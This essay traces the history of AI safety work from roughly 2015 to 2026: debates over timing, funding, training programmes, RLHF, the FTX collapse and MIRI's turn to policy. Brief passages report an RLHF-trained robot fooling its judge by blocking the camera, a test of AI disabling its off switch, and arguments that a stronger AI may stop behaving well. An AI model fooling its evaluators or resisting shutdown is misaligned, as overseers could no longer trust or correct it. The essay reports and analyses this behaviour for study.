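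He had some evidence for this. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI lab, had described superintelligence as so far off that "we can write science fiction about it". But LeCun also said people should think about an AI uprising and design precautions, however unlikely and distant. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft thought even a small chance of some of these scenarios justified time and effort.

The agreement was only that some people should be paid to do the work. It left open whether that meant five people or five thousand, and Ng had not clearly accepted even five. LeCun said there was "quite a bit of time". Alexander admitted that serious differences remained over how quickly to act, mostly because people disagreed about whether AI would improve too suddenly for anyone to deal with problems as they came up.

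### The optimists of 2019

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic that AI would turn out safe: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) reports that all five expected AI to improve without a sudden jump, and that several expected developers to fix problems as they found them. Shah thought AI systems would fail in ways that did not kill everyone before they failed in ways that did, and that people would learn from the early failures. Gleave described a common feeling among AI researchers that it was too early to start work on a problem that hundreds of times more people would naturally be working on later.

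Hanson made the fullest case for waiting in his interview with AI Impacts. He argued that later researchers will know more, and that money donors save now will give them more to work with. He said nobody should build a field until shortly before they need it, and asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 founding one to study nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several.

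His argument depends on how bumpy progress is. Suppose AI will arrive in a single jump, on average 200 years from now, and the jump is equally likely in any year. Then the chance of it happening next year is half a percent, which Hanson agreed would justify doing something. But he still thought, as in his debate with Yudkowsky, that innovation mostly comes in small steps. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. If AI is like that, and researchers have got only halfway after many decades, they are very unlikely to cover the other half in five years.

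That reasoning is sound if someone can tell where halfway is. Hanson relied on experienced AI researchers to judge this, and said they pretty uniformly thought they were not close.

Not all the other optimists drew his conclusion. Shah put the chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people worried about the long-term future, at around 90%. Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and thought a concerted effort could halve the loss. These figures are optimistic only compared with MIRI's. A one-in-ten chance that a bridge will collapse is not normally a reason to put off repairs. Shah agreed with almost all of Hanson's case, though he noticed that it was more or less an argument against doing his own job. Hanson was happy for perhaps a hundred people to pay attention to the problem. He worried more about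 its thousands of fans, whose confident predictions of doom might teach the public to ignore later warnings.

Much of the optimism depended on developers behaving sensibly once they saw a fault. But according to Bergal, MIRI's researchers expected developers to patch the system and put it back into use. Even Gleave thought the field had become almost obsessed with flashy results at the expense of rigorous engineering. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, a reply to Hanson, describes a series of worsening accidents that make the problem obvious to everyone. Every proposed fix either fails or makes the AI less effective, so people keep experimenting with the powerful version. Bergal said economists or sociologists might be better able than safety researchers to predict how developers would behave.

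### When a year of work is worth most

In 2014, Toby Ord tried to determine which kinds of work should come first. He thought specific research done early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because of the disadvantage of working on a distant danger, which he called nearsightedness.

Ord still thought some early work was valuable because it changes what happens afterwards. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more from turning round early. A person who learns a useful skill early has longer to use it, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work, at least until the movement has found most of the people who are easy to interest. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on setting direction, improving skills and finding people, and leaving most research on specific risks for later. He allowed for some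 early research, partly because academics would not respect a field with no results and partly because a movement that stayed abstract for long would struggle to survive.

Ord offered the tenth and the hundred as plausible figures but gave no data to support them. The hundred also holds only if recruits eventually stop recruiting and do some research.

A year later Owen Cotton-Barratt, also at FHI, put some of this into a model. He started from the fact that nobody knew even roughly how hard the control problem was. It might take ten researcher-years or a hundred thousand. In that situation, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, suggested that the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done before the solution is needed. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One more year is worth about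 one divided by the total:

benefit = k × ln(total researcher-years)

value of one extra year ≈ k ÷ total researcher-years

Here k is a constant that cancels out in comparisons.

Suppose AI might come soon, after only 10 researcher-years of work, or much later, after 1,000. One more researcher-year adds ln(11/10), or about 0.095, in the first case and ln(1001/1000), or about 0.001, in the second, so it is worth nearly a hundred times as much if AI comes soon.

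If hurried work has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of addressing the right problem, while later work is well aimed, the advantage disappears. With Ord's figure of one in ten, about a tenfold advantage remains, but that also disappears if AI is ten times less likely to come soon than late.

The total in this model is all the work done by the deadline, including work that nobody has started yet, so the first researchers' work isn't worth more simply because few people came before them. If a field will complete 1,000 researcher-years before the deadline, a year of work in 2015 and a year in 2040 both count towards the same 1,000 and are worth the same before any discount. Ord's discount then makes the 2015 year worth a tenth as much as the 2040 year. Early research has an advantage in this model only because AI might come early.

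Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at FHI to estimate the quantities he needed. He defined "soon" as human-level AI within 20 years and "later" as 20 to 70 years away.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI comes soon, compared with later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| How well present work would fit AI that comes soon, compared with later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline if AI comes later, compared with soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
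| Work already done on AI that comes later, compared with soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on AI that comes soon is about three times as valuable as extra work on later AI. His second model assumes that work attracts more work and that both efforts grow exponentially. It multiplies only the first and last medians, giving 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so in this model work on later AI is about one and a half times as valuable as work on AI that comes soon.

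The estimates behind the medians varied widely. In the first model, using the lowest estimate of every ratio gives about 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt said that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the conclusion. He was more confident that neither kind of work beat the other by several orders of magnitude, so it would be a mistake to ignore early AI just because it was unlikely.

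He also saw why people might ignore it anyway. If someone spends twenty years preparing for something with a 1% chance of happening, there is a 99% chance they will look as if they wasted their time.

### Szilárd, Asilomar and the growth of new fields

People who wanted to start early often cited two cases in which scientists had apparently foreseen a danger and acted in time. MIRI paid Katja Grace to check them, and neither turned out to be a very good example.

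The physicist Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than twenty-four hours after Rutherford dismissed atomic power, as Russell points out in a passage quoted by Slate Star Codex. This is a warning about experts who are sure something is far away. Szilárd secretly patented the idea in 1934, eleven years before the first bomb, and by 1936 had persuaded the British War Office to accept the patent and keep it secret, according to AI Impacts. It is not clear whether he wanted to hide the technology or alert the military, but Grace concluded that the patent did neither, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015) on her study.

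Szilárd's later efforts went somewhat better. He persuaded other physicists to hold back sensitive results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published a paper that led several countries to start weapons programmes. The secrecy probably slowed Germany's project, though that project was far behind for other reasons. In 1939 Szilárd and Einstein alerted President Roosevelt, who set up a committee, but it does not seem to be why the American programme later sped up. Szilárd had predicted the technology correctly and well in advance, but in the early years he found very little he could do about it that made a difference.

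The other case was the Asilomar conference of February 1975, at which biologists wrote safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's team had joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer to DNA from a common gut bacterium, and Berg had decided not to put the combined DNA back into the bacterium. In 1974 a committee he chaired asked scientists to suspend some experiments, and everyone complied. The conference ended the suspension, and the US National Institutes of Health adopted the conference's rules.

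Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) compared Asilomar with AI safety. Many leading biologists supported Asilomar, whereas AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. The biologists also worried about experiments they could already do. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on the Asilomar study says that the specific dangers were fairly immediate and turned out to be effectively nonexistent, although the conference seemed to improve laboratory safety in general. If anything, Asilomar supports Hanson, since the biologists waited until they had something concrete to worry about and still had time to stop. LeCun had used the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s as his model for AI.

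Two cases cannot prove much, especially since people remembered them because they sounded like successes. Ord (2022) later advised readers to treat the history of the atomic bomb as another traveller's account of a nearby land, not as a map.

In a 2017 study for Open Philanthropy of how young fields grow, Luke Muehlhauser found that the obvious methods, such as paying for conferences, courses, professorships and research centres, often work. That supports Ord's hope that early money can produce later researchers. But advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology courted the public before they had worked out the science, and researchers in neighbouring fields became hostile. An early start can therefore harm a field if it attracts attention before the field has results.

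### What machine learning researchers thought

Grace and her colleagues sent their 2016 survey to 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences and received 352 replies. They asked about a version of Russell's argument that advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals. Slate Star Codex reported that 70% thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, though only 5% ranked it among the most important in the field. 63% said working on the problem now was less valuable than working on other problems. Yet 47% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and only 11% wanted less.

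These answers are compatible. So few people worked on safety in 2016 that someone could want more of them without thinking that safety work was the best use of a typical researcher's time. Alexander had described the sceptics' view in roughly these terms.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 replies, and 69% now wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Most of the rise came before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In the 2023 survey, with 2,778 replies, the figure was about 70%. Fewer than one in five of those invited replied in either year, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer, so the rise is more reliable than the exact percentages.

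The researchers' predicted dates deserve less trust. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2062. When asked instead about every occupation, which should amount to much the same thing, they gave 2139. Their answer to the first question was still about 2060 in 2022, but a year later it was 2047.

### The cost of waiting after 2020

Many of the long forecasts now look badly wrong. The researchers of 2016 expected machines to need almost fifty years to do original high-level research in mathematics, but it took about ten. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...", October 2026). The same researchers thought AI research itself would take eighty years to automate.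 In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. Anthropic based this estimate partly on its own models' ratings. A 26% share is a long way from full automation, but it is even further from what people expected in 2016.

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so Ng could still be right that it is centuries away. But a donor who relied on that estimate in 2015 would have taken a much larger risk than Ng suggested. If Cotton-Barratt's colleagues had thought AI equally likely to come soon or later, his first model would have favoured work on the early case by 15 to 1, and even his second would have favoured it by 3 to 1.

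The optimists were also right that AI would improve in visible steps, giving researchers real systems to study before anyone had a superintelligence. Few people had planned for such systems in 2014, so someone who put off detailed research until 2020 may have lost little. Someone who put off training lost more. A student who started a five-year doctorate in 2015 finished just as large language models were becoming worth studying. One who waited for the models and started in 2020 finished in 2025, with far less time left to use what they had learned or teach others.

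## 2015–2022: Training programmes, and safety jobs inside AI companies

In 2015 someone who wanted a full-time job on the control problem could apply to little besides MIRI and a few university groups. By 2022 camps, fellowships and an online course prepared people for the field, and many of the people doing this work had jobs at the companies building the most advanced AI.

### Learning the subject

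MIRI found some of its researchers at workshops, where mathematicians and programmers spent about a week on open problems. Nate Soares, a Google engineer, attended one in 2013 and was running MIRI within two years. CFAR, which had taken over MIRI's training in reasoning, taught habits such as imagining that a plan has failed and asking why. In December 2016 CFAR's president, Anna Salamon, wrote on LessWrong about its new focus on AI safety, according to *Timeline of AI safety*.

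80,000 Hours, an effective altruist charity, gave career advice to people who might never have gone to a workshop. In 2017 it published an article on the pros and cons of working on AI safety, then Miles Brundage's guide to AI policy jobs.

| Programme | From | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI workshops | 2012 | Worked on logic and decision theory for about a week |
| MIRI Summer Fellows | 2015 | Spent three weeks on CFAR's reasoning methods and MIRI's research problems |
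| AI Safety Camp | April 2018 | Did a small research project in a team; the first camp, in Gran Canaria, lasted ten days |
| Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship | May 2018 | Received funding for research relevant to AI risk; 7 fellows in 2018 and 8 in 2019 |
| Berkeley course by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell | August 2018 | Studied decision theory, AI forecasts and technical safety problems for a semester |
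| AGI Safety Fundamentals | 2021 | Read a set curriculum and discussed it online in small groups |

The last of these grew into BlueDot Impact, which Open Philanthropy was funding by 2022. An online course could take far more people than a camp, and people with jobs could follow it in the evenings.

Reliable figures for how many participants went on to full-time safety work are hard to find for these years, although MATS, a fellowship that began in late 2021, later kept better records. Even a good count would be hard to interpret, because most people who attend a ten-day AI safety camp already want to work on the subject, and some would have done so without the camp.

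Open Philanthropy's fellowship came closest to the multi-year grants for young scientists that Yudkowsky had asked for in 2006. The eight fellows of 2019 shared $2,325,000, or about $290,000 each. Prizes were less successful. In 2017 Paul Christiano funded a $5,000 prize for published work on alignment, but the organisers ended it after four rounds because fewer people were taking part.

### Three years of savings

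In 2009 Yudkowsky had told most readers to earn money and donate it. By 2018 Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI and now helped run Russell's centre at Berkeley, was giving almost the opposite advice. When Raemon (2018), in *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, asked him what people who wanted to donate should do, Critch said that anyone with three years of living costs saved should quit their job, study AI full-time, work out what needed doing and do it.

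Raemon thought this a little extreme and added caveats. The savings had to pay for a comfortable life. The study itself might take six months to two years, and the rest of the money was there to keep people from worrying about running out. The advice was for people who could already direct their own study and were not in the middle of something equally important.

Critch had more urgent work than he could do and almost nobody to hand it to. Some people understood the theory but not how organisations deal with each other, and others had the opposite problem. He recommended learning statistics, calculus and linear algebra, and reading the latest papers from DeepMind and OpenAI. He also suggested paying for taxis and meal deliveries to save time, because he thought there might be only ten years left.

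He thought wealthy donors should pay for some people to study like this, but that they could afford only a few and would struggle to choose them, because the money would attract applicants whether or not they were any good. Someone who used their own savings would at least understand the coming changes, even if they never became useful to the field.

This solves the donor's problem by making the recruit pay instead. It also favours people from well-paid jobs, since few others can save three years of living costs. The urgency depended on a forecast that Raemon admitted was not very rigorous. He based much of his estimate of ten to twenty years on what clever people he respected seemed to think, and he saw a decent chance that they were copying one another.

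Donors took on some of the risk. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from effective altruists, made 23 grants worth $923,150 in total, about half of it for AI safety. Several went to individuals, and the fund shifted further towards funding individuals in 2020. The April 2019 grants averaged about $40,000, which few people could have lived on comfortably for three years.

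### Companies start hiring

The papers Critch told people to read came from AI companies, and so, increasingly, did the jobs.

DeepMind had links to the Singularity Institute's circle from the start. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. He and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were among the company's early investors. The people who ran the summit feared a careless AI project, but their conference helped one of the first companies that set out to build general AI find investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

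Safety also became easier to study in an ordinary machine learning job. In June 2016 Amodei, Christiano and four other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper described a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that was quicker than going round it, or switch off its vision so it could not see any mess. A company's researchers could reproduce problems like these in a simulation. DeepMind soon published a set of small simulated worlds for this purpose, including one that tested whether a program would disable its off switch. Existing programs did badly, as DeepMind expected, because nobody had designed them to pass.

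Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly because they worried about who would control advanced AI. It planned to spread AI's benefits, and at first the technology itself, as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy initially disagreed with sharing the technology so widely, because some breakthroughs might be too dangerous to release.

OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed something much larger. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million over three years, eight times what MIRI got later that year. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, OpenAI would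 probably have far more influence over the result than any group working only on reducing risk.

That is a sensible answer to a question Yudkowsky had left open in 2006, which was how researchers would get their solution into the first powerful AI. But the people who judged OpenAI's importance were not independent of it. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers for the view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading candidates. Two of those advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this on the grant page.

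A commenter on Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) suggested that the $30 million might really be for safety work inside OpenAI that was otherwise hard to fund. Someone replied that, if so, Open Philanthropy had grossly misrepresented the grant, since it had said the case for the grant depended on the partnership.

Others later asked whether OpenAI had needed the grant to survive. In a forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had looked through messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without it, but might have run short of money sooner and raised more before 2019. Another commenter wondered whether OpenAI would have lasted long enough to impress Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019.

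The board seat's effect is also unclear. In 2018 OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI first. A year later it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control to raise more money. The board tried and failed to remove Altman in late 2023, which suggests that a seat on it gave less influence than Open Philanthropy had hoped.

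Some of OpenAI's safety researchers had already left. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic, which planned to build powerful models and study how to keep them under control. Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million. Anthropic's founders argued that researchers need the most capable models to find out how such models fail. This may well be true, but it means a company founded for safety has to keep up with its competitors, and each new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry.

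### Training a model on people's preferences

One method developed partly by safety researchers shows what they could achieve inside companies, and why some people wished they hadn't.

It is easy to recognise a good backflip but hard to write a formula for one. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Amodei and Legg, taught a simulated robot to do backflips by showing a person pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. About 900 answers were enough. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For a chatbot, it works roughly like this:

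1. Developers train a language model to predict text, then show it examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two or more answers to the same question, and people choose the one they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people chose.
4. The first model answers many more questions, and the developers adjust it to produce answers that score well.

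The reward model usually turns scores into predictions with this formula:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A and B have the same score, the chance is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as well as possible. In the fourth step, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because a model trained only to get a high score may produce odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

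The method's main weakness was visible from the beginning. In one early experiment, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that the person judging it thought it had succeeded. RLHF rewards whatever looks good to the judge, and a judge who cannot follow a long proof or a large program is easier to fool than one watching a robot.

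Christiano knew this, and hoped to get a simple version working and then improve it, for example by having AI systems help people judge answers they could not check alone. OpenAI's team finished its first project with language models in 2019. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. That November it released ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

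### Did safety researchers speed up AI?

ChatGPT's success started an argument about whether the research on RLHF should have been done. Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defended it, and the most detailed criticism appeared in the comments.

The critic thought that RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. The only other company to set up this kind of training was Anthropic, which had many of the same people, so he doubted that it would have happened anyway.

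Christiano replied that ChatGPT was popular because it was free and easy to use, and because people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, and that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well.

Two OpenAI models from 2022 allowed a partial test of RLHF's effect. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on answers that reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model. Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest. One user who had tried to converse with the older model was unimpressed and found ChatGPT clearly better. But the newer model may also have learned from different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he considered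 it unfit to sell. He thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was relying on another reader's guess.

The two sides came closer when they compared numbers. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2–5% of it. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring general AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought this money was perhaps three to five times as harmful as other AI spending because more of it went directly towards general AI. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's estimate gives three to ten weeks. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, which an average like this can easily hide.

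These figures are informed guesses at best. If they are roughly right, safety researchers gave up only a short delay, and the question is whether they got enough in return. They gained models that were easier to direct and realistic examples of a system misleading its judges. They also learned how to turn a safety idea into something that works, which Christiano thought theorists such as Yudkowsky underestimated. He expected most useful safety research to happen once people could study systems much closer to being dangerous.

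If, as Christiano argued, other companies would soon have developed RLHF for commercial reasons, safety researchers did little harm by developing it first, but they also deserve less credit for making chatbots controllable. He answered that doing something sooner and in a different way still matters, but this applies to the harm as much as to the benefit.

It is harder to show that the researchers gained influence. Unlike most university researchers, they had built something their employers needed. But RLHF also improved the companies' products, so its use does not show whether a company would accept a safety method that made its product worse or delayed it. OpenAI later gave safety researchers a large project, the Superalignment team, and several of them resigned.

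### The FTX Future Fund

While companies were hiring, a new donor promised to fund much of the work outside them. Sam Bankman-Fried had gone into finance, and then cryptocurrency, to earn money to give away. His exchange, FTX, made him a billionaire. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) promised at least $100 million, and possibly as much as $1 billion, that year for projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Safe AI was one of the fund's main areas of interest.

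By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which about $20 million was for AI.

| Who chose the projects | Grants | Total | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside regrantors, most with budgets of their own | 168 | $31 million | $11 million |
| Staff, from an open call | 69 | $27 million | $5 million |
| Staff, from projects they already knew | 25 | $73 million | $5 million |

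The open call gave people three weeks to apply. More than 1,700 did, and about 4% were successful. The fund also trusted more than a hundred people, called regrantors, to find good projects, and it usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Relying on people who knew the applicants was one way to keep out the insincere ones Yudkowsky had warned about, but it also helped people with the right friends. The experiment ended too soon for anyone to know how good the choices were.

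By September the fund had awarded $160 million, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022). On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy. The fund's team resigned the same day, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from his customers, and a jury convicted him a year later.

Some grantees depended on this money. Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) described Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, who had to drop out when his funding disappeared. At least 20 researchers at leading universities had received grants of more than $100,000 each. University projects had received over $13 million in total, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

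Open Philanthropy was now by far the largest remaining donor, and it had many more applicants. It said it would have to raise its standards for grants of this kind and might offer smaller amounts. It also invited applications from the fund's grantees, including those who had received their money and wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. One grant of $350,000 supported research at the University of Maryland on how neural networks generalise. Another $753,162 helped people change their career plans.

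Grantees who had been paid worried instead that they would have to give the money back, because a bankruptcy court can order the return of gifts a company made before it failed. Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that FTX's estate looked into recovering $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed 80,000 Hours, paid $26.8 million to settle its case, then announced in *EV updates* that it planned to make its projects independent. According to a post about the *FTX Examiner Report*, the estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, and decided that the smallest grants were not worth pursuing. Some people with small grants still received letters demanding repayment. Most of them remained at risk until November 2024, when the estate's deadline for new claims expired.

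The collapse also damaged the reputation of effective altruism, where many safety researchers had first heard about the problem. Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, worried that talented students might now avoid the field. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money supported Open Philanthropy, said the movement had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or given him a convenient excuse for it.

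Most of FTX's money for AI had gone to Anthropic rather than to these grantees. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million given or promised to AI organisations, of which $500 million went to Anthropic. That money had bought shares, so Anthropic did not have to give it back. FTX's estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

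## 2020–2026: Why some founders stopped relying on research

In December 2020 MIRI, the first institute to pay people to work on the control problem, admitted that its main research project had largely failed. Its leaders had spent most of two decades arguing that a few exceptional researchers might solve the problem in time. Over the next five years they stopped expecting that and instead asked governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI.

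### The project MIRI gave up

The project began in 2017. Developers build modern AI by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its score. Nobody designs the result, and it is hard to interpret. Nate Soares, who by then ran MIRI, hoped to find a practical way to build AI without gradient descent, so that people could understand a system's thinking and choose its goals. MIRI kept most of the work secret.

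In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. It was moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. He did not know whether the theory was flawed, the subject was too hard, or MIRI had done the work badly. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the project. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million that year, and Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million.

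This failure is weak evidence about alignment research in general. MIRI had deliberately avoided the methods behind the most capable systems, and outsiders could not read its unpublished work to see which of Soares's three explanations was right. But MIRI's leaders were no more hopeful about other alignment research. They thought most of the field was either working on side issues or relying on assumptions that left out the hard part.

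Yudkowsky's writing became bleaker. In late 2021, in a passage that MIRI quotes, he called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. On April Fools' Day 2022 he announced a "Death With Dignity" strategy on LessWrong, though his despair was sincere. He suggested that people measure their work by how much it improved humanity's log odds of survival. On that scale, raising the chance from one in a million to two in a million counts about as much as raising it from 1% to 2%. A bigger gain in log odds from the same starting point is also a bigger gain in probability, so the scale hardly changes which project to choose and mostly gives people who expect to fail a reason to keep working.

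That June he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, with more than forty numbered reasons to expect disaster. Many of them rest on his argument that people have to get alignment right on the first system able to kill them.

### Policy before research

MIRI then changed its strategy because it had less hope in a technical solution and had found the public easier to talk to than it expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the most-read page on the magazine's site for a week. When MIRI's Malo Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI, the majority leader opened it by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday.

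By 2024 MIRI was putting policy and communications ahead of research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) described the objective as convincing major powers to shut down the most advanced AI development worldwide. MIRI still thought such efforts "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

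Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote. She thought MIRI was better suited to research than to campaigning, and that it should help write safety standards and persuade scientists and company decision-makers. She did not expect much from regulation within one to three years. No government had imposed a halt by December 2026, so she has been right about that so far.

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer wanted today's researchers to spend a halt working on alignment. They thought people should first make themselves more intelligent, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. In 2006 Yudkowsky had rejected waiting for enhanced humans because he thought AI would probably arrive first. A long enough halt would remove that objection, but it would have to be very long. One commenter on MIRI's strategy thought that copying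 minds was many decades away and that breeding more intelligent people would take generations. Governments would have to keep the agreement through dozens of elections and changes of leader, while computers kept getting cheaper.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares put the case to the general public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers cannot reliably give an AI the goals they intend, and that a superintelligence with other goals would kill everyone. People normally solve problems this hard by trial and error, but here one serious error could leave nobody to try again. Companies are also making AI more capable much faster than anyone is learning to control it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the only safe course is for nobody to build superintelligence until the problem is solved.

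*Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's companion website, contrasts AI engineers with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor. The operators neglected careful safety manuals for a machine that scientists understood well, while AI engineers have no such manuals. On this argument, it makes no difference whether good or bad people win the race, since an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". In 2006 Yudkowsky had hoped that one careful team would finish first and protect everyone else, but he no longer thought any team could be careful enough.

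Much of this depends on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to a superintelligence. If they do, developers can make their mistakes early, while the mistakes are survivable. Yudkowsky and Soares think most lessons won't carry over, because a system too weak to defeat humans has a reason to behave well and a stronger one may not. Nobody can check this in advance, which is a good reason to be afraid but also to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of the outcome.

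Someone can favour a halt without being nearly certain of disaster, though. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and that a halt would cut the risk to 5%. With about 8 billion people alive, the halt would save 400 million lives on average. Roughly 60 million people die every year. If a safe superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, an assumption that favours building it, a halt of about seven years would lose as many lives as it saves. A three-year halt would then clearly be worth it and a thirty-year halt would not, but if people not yet born also count, even a long halt looks worthwhile. If the risk is 95%, as the book's title more or less implies, almost any halt that works would be worth it.

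### From one team to every country

Yudkowsky's original plan needed only one able group, but a halt would need the cooperation of nearly everyone who could build superintelligent AI. That is close to the kind of strategy requiring unanimity that he had called unworkable. MIRI's version is a little easier, because a few major powers could agree among themselves and enforce the rule on everyone else. But he had also warned that persuading a majority takes decades, and when MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that human-level general AI was nine years away.

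According to the companion page, stopping might not be very hard, and the main obstacle is leaders who do not realise the danger. The history of the atomic bomb gives some reason to doubt this. In 1946 the United States offered to put the bomb under international control, but within a year the plan had failed. The United States and the Soviet Union both knew what the bomb could do, since it had already destroyed two cities, but they did not trust each other.

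A campaign for a halt can do some good even if it fails. It might lead to slower development or better inspection, and MIRI hoped to prepare laws that governments could pass quickly after a serious accident.

### Why others kept going

Some readers of MIRI's strategy thought it had given up on research too soon. One estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. A problem can look hopeless until somebody finds the right concept. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, before Einstein showed that they did not need it. This is a good argument for funding people with unusual ideas, but it does not address MIRI's complaint about the deadline, because the right idea could take three years or fifty to arrive.

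People at the AI companies had more practical reasons for optimism. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic said their more powerful models also followed users' intentions better most of the time, though the consequences could be worse when they did not. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic published a 186-page report in August 2026 and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. That month, OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks.

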